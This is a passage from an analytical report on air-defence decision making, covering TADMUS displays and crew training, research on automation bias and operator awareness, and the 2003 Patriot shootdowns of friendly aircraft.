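Eight expert teams tried an early version of the new display in a CIC simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the display and two without, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios presented many contacts in a short time, and a good number of them were ambiguous. At set moments the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether the teams had warned and defended against threats when the rules of engagement required it.

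Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time reading sensor data to each other. Officers looked at the display in about two thirds of the observations and rated its usefulness almost 6 out of 7 on average.

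These results suggest that the display reduced the risk of a missed engagement. They are much weaker evidence about mistaken engagements. The main measures counted dangerous contacts that teams caught, and Morrison and colleagues report no matching count of harmless contacts that teams treated as dangerous. A display that made officers more suspicious of every contact could have produced similar gains. The officers thought the basis for assessment would help them avoid firing on friendly and neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion.

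The researchers also predicted, wrongly, that teams with the display would delay provocative steps, such as warning an aircraft or pointing a fire-control radar at it. They found no difference in how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated. They then argued that such steps might be a poor measure, since a well-informed commander could reasonably hold back. That may be right, but it means the result can't be used as evidence that the display helps.

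TADMUS also trained whole teams, because the person deciding can't use what a teammate knows unless the teammate passes it on. In one method, the leader gives regular spoken updates so everyone works from the same picture. A later version taught leaders to point out what was missing, doubtful or contradictory, which invites junior sailors to speak up if they know something relevant. It also taught team members to argue against each other's assessments. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned a last round of research to combine team training with the new display.

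### Teaching officers to question a pattern

Training officers to be more thorough can make them perform worse. Klein cites a 1994 experiment by Driskell, Salas and Hall, who trained experienced Navy officers to scan all the relevant evidence systematically and review it before deciding. These officers did worse than those who could look at only what they needed, in any order.

Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996), in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*, proposed that officers supplement recognition by checking the pattern they recognise for gaps, conflicting evidence and shaky assumptions. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, built a course around this idea. It taught officers to act at once unless three conditions all held: the delay was acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation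 was unusual.

If all three held, the officer built a story around his assessment to explain why this enemy would attack this ship with this aircraft and how it had found its target. He tested the story against the evidence, judged whether it needed too many unlikely assumptions, and prepared in case it was wrong. In one exercise, he had to imagine that an infallible crystal ball showed his conclusion was false, and explain how the evidence could still be true. He then had to assume that this explanation was also wrong and find another.

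In one of the real incidents the course drew on, an aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low with its radar off and not answering IFF. Everything suggested an attack except its slow speed. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator tried to explain the speed. If the pilot were searching for the ship by eye, he would be flying a search pattern, but his course was straight. If someone on shore had told him where the ship was, he would be heading directly for it, and he wasn't. If he were searching by radar, the ship would have detected it. The only remaining explanation was that he meant to fire blind, which seemed far-fetched. The coordinator held fire and warned the aircraft with fire-control radar. Its transponder immediately came on with a friendly reply.

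Another case, from the Gulf of Sidra off Libya, shows how a wrong pattern can be replaced. An aircraft appeared at close range, flew towards the ship and began to circle. The tactical action officer thought it was an attacker whose radar had broken. His captain thought it was an American pilot with a broken radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular course that identifies a returning friendly aircraft. Both explanations assumed broken equipment, but the captain found it harder to believe that an attacker would circle in plain view. He kept weapons ready in case he was wrong, but he was right. The new pattern came from a second person, and it may be easier to offer a new pattern than to abandon one's own.

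Both incidents ended well, but the same kind of reasoning can also lead a crew to dismiss a real alarm. Stark's officers also had a plausible explanation when they expected the Mirage to fly past.

Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. At the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training and 20 others spent the time on unrelated material. At the Naval Postgraduate School, 35 officers from several services had two longer sessions, with no control group. In both studies the researchers paused simulated scenarios three times and asked written questions about a contact's intent.

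| Measure | Surface Warfare Officers School: untrained / trained | Naval Postgraduate School: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found per pause | 0.9 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Alternative assessments per pause | 3.3 / 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7 / 3.8 |
| Agreement with the expert, in one of two scenarios | 43% / 77% | 60% / 81% (significant at one pause only) |

In the first study, trained officers were also about twice as likely to make a contingency plan for firing (13% against 6% per pause). Confidence did not fall in either study. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, likewise found in a separate Army test that training did not lower officers' confidence in their evaluations.

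The course clearly taught officers to find more conflicting evidence when asked for it. The evidence that it made their judgements more accurate is weaker. Accuracy improved in only one of the two scenarios in each study, and the standard for accuracy was the opinion of one retired officer, who had designed the scenarios. The study at the Postgraduate School had no control group, so some of the gain there could have come from practice with the simulator.

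At the Surface Warfare Officers School, accuracy improved in the scenario where the contact might have been on a rescue mission, and untrained officers were more likely to call that contact hostile. A course that made officers more reluctant to call any contact hostile would raise their scores in that scenario without making them better at telling attackers from rescuers. The unchanged accuracy in the other scenario is evidence against this explanation only if the correct answer there was "hostile".

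### From the simulator to combat

Officers seem to think in much the same way in the simulator as they do at sea. Feature matching was the main strategy in both the accounts of real incidents and the simulator tests, and officers in the simulator made kinds of memory errors that crews have also made at sea.

We have less reason to expect the measured improvements to carry over in full. Cohen's officers wrote their answers while the scenario was paused, and they couldn't fire, manoeuvre or radio the contact. The crystal-ball exercise takes a few minutes, which is about all the time the captain of Vincennes had. After half an hour of practice, trainees began to think of exceptions without the exercise, which may be faster. But the tests didn't measure whether officers could do this under time pressure, let alone with a missile approaching.

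Simulators also change what officers expect. Officers taking an air-defence test know that something will probably happen, while on a real patrol almost every contact is harmless. Researchers added ambiguous contacts, which makes the tests more informative but gives officers little practice at staying alert through weeks of ordinary traffic.

Greater confidence after training is useful only if officers become more confident in their correct judgements. *Measuring the Meta and Cognitive abilities of Air Defence* (2017) proposes checking this by scoring operators' accuracy in realistic scenarios and comparing it with their confidence.

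The Office of Naval Research says that TADMUS "revolutionized Navy team training" and that its display technologies fundamentally changed the command systems on deployed ships. These claims come from the programme's own sponsor and concern how widely the Navy adopted the work. Mistaken engagements are so rare that even a decade without one would be weak evidence that the new training and displays had made them less likely.

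## Does automation lighten the load or weaken the crew's understanding?

The TADMUS researchers' display left the decisions to the officers. A system that also makes some of the decisions can save a crew a lot of work. But people who watch a machine do a job often understand the situation less well than people who do the job themselves, and they tend to follow the machine when it is wrong. Whether the help is worth these risks depends on how often the machine fails and how serious each failure is.

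### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what it will do next. An operator has all three if he notices a track at 11,000 feet, realises it is climbing inside an airway, and expects it to fly past.

Low workload doesn't guarantee good awareness. The crew of the Stark had little to do and still misjudged what the Mirage was doing. The Vincennes crew misjudged the airliner when they had far too much to do.

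Researchers usually measure workload by asking people to rate it. The best-known questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Researchers can also add a second task, such as responding to a light. The worse people do on the second task, the less spare capacity the main task leaves them.

Researchers can measure awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking questions such as "Which unknown aircraft is closest, and is it climbing?" They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. This method partly tests memory, and an operator who knows where to find an aircraft's height may not bother to memorise it. Researchers can also leave the screens on and time the answers. Asking people to rate their own awareness is less useful, because someone who has missed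 an aircraft doesn't know they missed it.

The crew also has to know what the machine is doing. A slide presentation by SA Technologies, the consulting firm of the engineer Mica Endsley, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots may have confused two modes of the autopilot, entering a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, that angle is a descent of about 850 feet per minute. An air-defence operator who is wrong about whether the system is in automatic mode could make a similar mistake.

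### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and the operator no longer does the routine work that would have prepared them for it. Manual skills fade without practice. Operators also learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't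 have those skills.

An operator who only watches also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An air-defence operator who has to take over from the machine may have less than a minute to do the same.

Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

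Bainbridge's most radical point is that when a computer makes decisions faster and more accurately than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. He can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and she called the job of monitoring the computer "an impossible task". Her argument goes too far for air defence when the crew has separate evidence, such as news of a late departure, but it is much harder to answer when the crew has only the computer's own readings.

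Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely get to practise.

### Operators who became supervisors

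After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) of the US Army Research Laboratory applied these ideas to air defence. In *The Human Side of Automation*, they argued that crews had changed from operators into supervisors, and that the Army didn't understand the new job well.

In supervisory control, a person plans a task, instructs a computer to do it, monitors the computer, intervenes when needed and learns from the result. Thomas Sheridan developed the idea while studying space flight, where signals take too long for people on Earth to steer a distant craft continuously. He proposed that people on Earth set the goals and an onboard computer handle the details. A Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode gives the computer a job he was doing himself and has to judge when to take it back.

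Hawley and colleagues expected two main problems, loss of situation awareness and loss of skill. They also warned that the tasks automation leaves to a supervisor may not make up a coherent job. A supervisor who can't see how those tasks fit together will struggle to form a mental model of how the system turns its inputs into actions, and without that model can't tell when the system is going wrong.

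Automation can also weaken the crew's teamwork. Crew members talk to each other less when the machine is working well, so they may be out of practice when they suddenly need to coordinate. An operator's mistake can also endanger more than one aircraft, because a bad identification rule, once activated, applies to every aircraft that meets its criteria.

Patriot training did not prepare crews for this. Hawley and colleagues observed that instructors taught facts and rules in the classroom and button-pressing in the simulator, but gave trainees little practice in using that knowledge to make decisions. Official inquiries had already criticised the Army's reliance on "rote drills". Drills work well for teaching a crew to set up a launcher, but they prepare it poorly for noticing that the computer has misidentified an aircraft.

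The report was an introduction for commanders and designers. It drew mostly on research in aviation, factories and power plants, and didn't measure the awareness or workload of Patriot crews. It gave a plausible account of how automation could weaken a crew's understanding, but didn't estimate how much it had done so.

### Losing track while the machine decides

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether people lose awareness when a machine makes their decisions. Participants chose routes in a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions using stored rules. The researchers then made the program fail, so participants had to decide for themselves.

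Participants with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Automation mainly reduced their understanding of the information, and they still noticed it about as well as before. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working things out to passively receiving the answers. If the same is true in air defence, an operator could correctly read out a track's height and still not realise what it meant.

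A later experiment shows that the loss isn't inevitable. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people did a simulated control task with different parts of it automated. Having the computer carry out decisions helped most while everything worked, but made it harder to recover from a failure. When the computer chose between options, participants had lower workload and better awareness, possibly because they had more attention to spare for the situation. So the effect depends on which part of the job the machine takes over and on what people do with the time they save.

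### Missing what the machine misses

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking the available evidence. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it.

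The best-known experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same study. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that indicated when they needed to respond and how. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the instruments were always right.

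There were 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to mislead them.)

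Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the aided group did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and losing about six when the aid was silent or wrong.

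The aid was worth having if all errors are equally harmful, but it did more harm than good if an error made when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one. In air defence the ratio could be far higher, because following a wrong "hostile" label may kill an airliner's passengers, while a routine slip may only delay a radio call. But the balance can also favour automation, since a system that helps a crew notice a missile they would otherwise have missed could save the ship.

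The aid didn't make the work feel easier, as both groups reported equal difficulty and effort. The aided students also tracked the target with the joystick no better than the others. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. Telling operators that a system makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough, because these students knew the aid made mistakes and followed it anyway.

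Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later look at the results, so a third factor, such as general conscientiousness, might explain both the sense of accountability and the better performance. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected signals that had never appeared, much as several people on Vincennes remembered the Mode 2 reply and the descent.

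A second person may not help much. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. This makes sense, because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has nothing to prompt a check when the machine is silent. The findings also suggest that if three people in a Patriot shelter all watch the same computer's output, they provide much less protection than three independent safeguards would.

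### When better automation makes failures worse

In a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, 18 people in a simulated command post decided which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Some automated aids only organised the information, while others recommended decisions. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

Reliable advice made people decide faster. When aids that were 80% reliable were wrong, people's accuracy fell more if the aid recommended a decision than if it only organised information. When aids that were 60% reliable were wrong, both kinds reduced accuracy. Hawley and colleagues, who cited the study before its publication, concluded that the more reliable automation is, the more harm it does when it fails.

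That lesson is about the harm from each failure, which can rise even as the total harm falls. A more reliable system leaves the crew worse off overall only if the operator's vigilance falls very steeply. Suppose a system misidentifies 10 contacts in 100 and its operator catches 95% of the mistakes, so one mistake gets through for every 200 contacts. The system is then improved until it misidentifies only one contact in 100. If the operator, now less watchful, catches only 40% of the mistakes, slightly more get through than before, about one for every 167 contacts. If the operator still catches 70%, two fifths fewer get through than before.

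In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. The losses were greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do.

In air defence, the boundary between analysing information and recommending action is blurred. A computer that labels a contact "hostile" is officially only doing analysis, but the label has such serious consequences that a hurried operator may treat it as a recommendation to fire.

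### Who follows the advice?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied reliance on AI with a task much closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People's responses to the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

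The large sample makes this good evidence that reliance doesn't simply rise or fall with experience. It is weaker evidence about air-defence crews, because the participants were members of the public and nobody was in danger. Experience with AI in general also differs from experience with a particular system, through which an operator might learn exactly when to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of drivers in which people who first used a more capable automated system transferred their trust to other systems that might be less capable.

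### How much does the person contribute?

A requirement for human approval means little if the person always agrees with the machine. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use a way of measuring how much the person adds. If X is the person's choice and Y is the system's classification, the person's share of responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X).

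H(X) is the entropy of the person's choice, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about it. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the system's classification. The result ranges from 0, when the classification completely determines the choice, to 1, when the person chooses independently of it.

Suppose a system labels half of all contacts hostile and half friendly. An operator who always follows the label has a share of 0%. If he overrides each kind of label one time in ten, the entropy of his decisions, H(X), is 1 bit and their entropy given the label, H(X|Y), is 0.47 bits, so his share is 47%. If he overrides each kind one time in a hundred, his share is 8%.

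The earlier identification test flagged nine missiles and 41 friendly aircraft. If an operator approves all 50 shots, his share is 0. If he checks each flag, rejects 37 of the friendly aircraft and approves the other 13 shots, his share is about 24%, although he has prevented nine tenths of the mistaken engagements. If he instead rejects 37 of the flagged contacts at random, his share is still 24%, but he will probably let through about seven of the nine missiles.

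The measure therefore shows how independent a person's choices are, but not how good they are. An operator who checks every label against separate evidence and finds them all correct scores 0, the same as one who approves every shot without looking, even though only the first would have caught a mistake. Because the measure is an average over many decisions, it also can't be used to determine who was responsible for one particular shot.

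Douer and Meyer tested their predictions on 60 students, who had to decide whether rectangles came from a group of long or short ones. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified each rectangle. The researchers made the task easier for half of the students. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time.

| Student | System | Best share for the student | Actual share |
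|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students relied far too little on the accurate system. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. By the study's measure of sensitivity, they would have been right about 84% of the time at a neutral threshold, against 87% for the system alone. Accurate students working with the same system would have been right about 90% of the time, so their judgement improved on the system's. A person in the loop can make decisions better or worse, depending on how much information that person has that the system lacks.

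### Ignoring good advice

These students made the opposite mistake to those in Skitka's experiment. Douer and Meyer explain that following a system when it raises an alarm and relying on it when it is silent are partly separate habits. An operator may therefore dismiss alarms after many false ones and still assume that silence means safety.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate system can give mostly false alarms, as the earlier identification test did. An operator who learns to doubt the alarms is being reasonable, but he may also ignore a real one.

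Distrust can also add work. Bainbridge described a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. At one automated plant, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there. Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that trust is slow to recover after a failure, and that people stop trusting a system with regular faults until they understand the pattern and learn to work around it.

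Kahn and colleagues use Aegis as their example of a bias against automation. On Vincennes, the system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the officers acted on a crewman's shouted report that it was descending. They had accepted the system's radar data for the aircraft's position, so they didn't distrust Aegis as a whole.

Operators need to trust a system enough to use its good advice but still catch its mistakes, and they can learn how much to trust it only by finding out when it was wrong. The students in Douer and Meyer's study saw the right answer after every choice, had 50 practice attempts with each system, and still misjudged how much to rely on it. An air-defence crew may watch thousands of harmless tracks without learning how the system would label a real attacker.

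## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions. The batteries targeted the Tornado and the F/A-18 because the system displayed the jets, or something near them, as missiles.

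### The Tornado

Late on 22 March, the Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

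The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track's IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the self-defence rules let them fire without asking anyone.

The computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available around the world, so a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

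The crew's own query added little because the computer had already used the missing reply to choose its label. If one friendly aircraft in twenty fails to answer and a missile never answers, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the target is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 20. A second missing reply from the same failed transponder adds no information, but a crew that treats it as new evidence will multiply the odds by 20 again.

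The board inferred that the IFF on the Tornado, ZG710, had a fault, but never found it. Ground crew had checked Mode 4, the encrypted mode, before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission. It ruled out the navigator having switched the IFF off, and thought a power failure was the most likely cause. Some power failures might not show up in the cockpit, in which case the airmen could not have known to follow the procedure for aircraft with broken IFF.

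The battery was also still waiting for its communications suite to arrive from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had no Mode 1 codes, which all coalition aircraft were using, and the board thought its isolation might have made the codes harder to get.

The board listed eight contributory factors. Fixing any one of several might have saved the aircraft.

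| What went wrong | Would fixing it alone have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF did not reply | Yes. The board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the shot. |
| The missile criteria were too broad | Probably, if tighter criteria had excluded a jet descending to land. |
| The rules allowed a self-defence shot based on the label | Only if stricter rules had demanded evidence that pointed to a friendly aircraft. |
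| Training taught crews to fire early and trust the system | Probably. The board thought the computer would have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. |
| The battery lacked its communications suite | Probably. The board thought a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. |
| The battery had no Mode 1 codes | Only if the aircraft could still answer in Mode 1, which is doubtful after a power failure. |
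| Flight procedures took no account of the Patriot batteries' positions | Possibly. The aircraft might have taken a different route. |

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The board's figure is one minute, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the moment the system classified the Tornado as a missile to its destruction. The interceptor's flight time would explain only part of the difference. A press report in the AI Incident Database puts the aircraft 16 miles from the battery, or "one minute's flying time", when it was hit. That would mean a speed of 960 miles an hour, far too fast for a Tornado coming in to land, so the minute may be the flying time of the missile the crew thought they were facing. The board had witness statements from both sides, so its figure deserves the most weight. But if The Cove is right, the crew might have had time to call the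 neighbouring battery.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense". Central Command officials blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. In its statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004), the British government also blamed the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement. The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will always fail, and an air-defence system has to allow for that.

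McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (2013) uses the case to argue against investigations that stop once they find an operator to blame. It follows the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that accidents can result from how components interact even when none has failed. The Tornado shootdown nearly fits this description. The aircraft's IFF had probably failed, but it flew at the published speeds and heights, the computer applied its criteria, and the Patriot crew followed their rules.

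### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed it was an enemy battery.

The pilot could tell from a radar lock that someone was tracking him, but he could not be sure who. He might have asked an airborne radar aircraft to find out. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that other pilots had made "frantic calls" to have Patriot crews break a lock. They had also released chaff and manoeuvred hard. A pilot who made that call risked being shot down while he waited for an answer. A Patriot had destroyed the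 Tornado only the day before, by local time.

It is unclear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* says it had locked on in preparation for a shot. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop a mistaken launch. The Defense Science Board's one-sentence public account does not confirm StrategyPage's claim, and it does not say how long the pilot had to decide or whether anyone else approved his shot.

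The Patriot crews' fear of anti-radiation missiles was reasonable. In these three incidents, though, the only real one came from an American jet.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before Patriot fired. John Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries provided this by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby. The system then could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

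This arrangement was seriously flawed because making a launcher ready, even if only to prepare to fire, removed the last barrier to firing when the system was in automatic mode.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were passing near Karbala on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile, and its crew decided it was heading for them and the troops they were defending. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

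Hawley's account differs. He says the missile track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its seeker to search for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

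In Central Command's account, people mistook a jet for a missile, while in Hawley's, there was a track that matched no real object and a jet happened to be nearby. Hawley's team read inquiry documents that the public has not seen, and his version explains how an aircraft could seem to be moving like a ballistic missile. But he published it fourteen years later, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

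The accounts also differ on who authorised the shot. Central Command said the command centre ordered it, but in Hawley's account nobody knowingly did. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, which could fit either version. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley thought was hindsight bias. Central Command eventually said it would discipline nobody.

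The interference could have come from several Patriot radars watching the same part of the sky, though Hawley does not give a cause. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If it processes another radar's pulse as its own echo, it calculates a distance to an object that is not there. If the two radars send pulses at slightly different rates, the false echo may arrive a little earlier each time. An echo that arrives ten microseconds earlier every second looks like an object approaching at 1,500 metres per second, which is a believable speed for a ballistic missile.

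Interference like this can also make a second report much less valuable. Suppose a radar shows a false missile in one situation out of a thousand. If two radars make their errors independently, a second report multiplies the odds that the missile is real by about 1,000. If the second radar is also misled half the times the first one is, its report only doubles those odds. The command centre's agreement may have added even less, because it was working from its batteries' reports. To tell a real object from two separate false ones, someone would have had to check whether both radars placed the object at the same point in the sky.

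After the second shootdown, the Air Force required specific permission for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says getting permission would often take too long against a ballistic missile. The rule greatly reduced the risk of another mistaken engagement but raised the risk of failing to engage a real threat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

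American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly jets. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the share of mistaken engagements at 18% and calls it unacceptable.

The rate of two mistakes in eleven engagements is a poor guide to how often Patriot would make such mistakes in another war. Even if every engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. Conditions also varied, because units changed their procedures after the Tornado was shot down.

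The figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 missiles and still shot down two jets, the share would have been about 2%, although just as many airmen would have died. Comparing the two losses with the 41,000 coalition sorties gives a better measure of the danger to pilots.

Two shootdowns are too few to show which cause mattered most, or whether crews using manual control would have done better. They do show that different failures could lead Patriot to destroy friendly jets within the same two weeks. This is more worrying because, according to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War.

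Patriot did well at avoiding the opposite error, failing to stop an enemy missile. The Defense Science Board counts eight of its nine engagements of ballistic missiles as clear successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The system's readiness to fire quickly was useful against missiles, but it also endangered friendly aircraft.

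### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootdowns. He worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

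Hawley traced the problem to Patriot's design. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to intercept nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would hardly matter. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, where a track is much easier to misidentify. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with instructions not to use automatic mode, but grew more confident in the mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

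Designers had automated many tasks without working out whether operators could do the remaining ones. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation", and it closely resembles the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Operational tests had revealed mistakes the system made, but the crews' training did not cover them. The prevailing culture valued "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

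The Army judged crews ready for combat if they performed their drills well, so a crew could look excellent without ever dealing with a false label. Hawley also found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

Hawley therefore claims that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated system". An operator who cannot tell when a label is wrong has no good reason to reject it, so requiring the operator's approval changes little.

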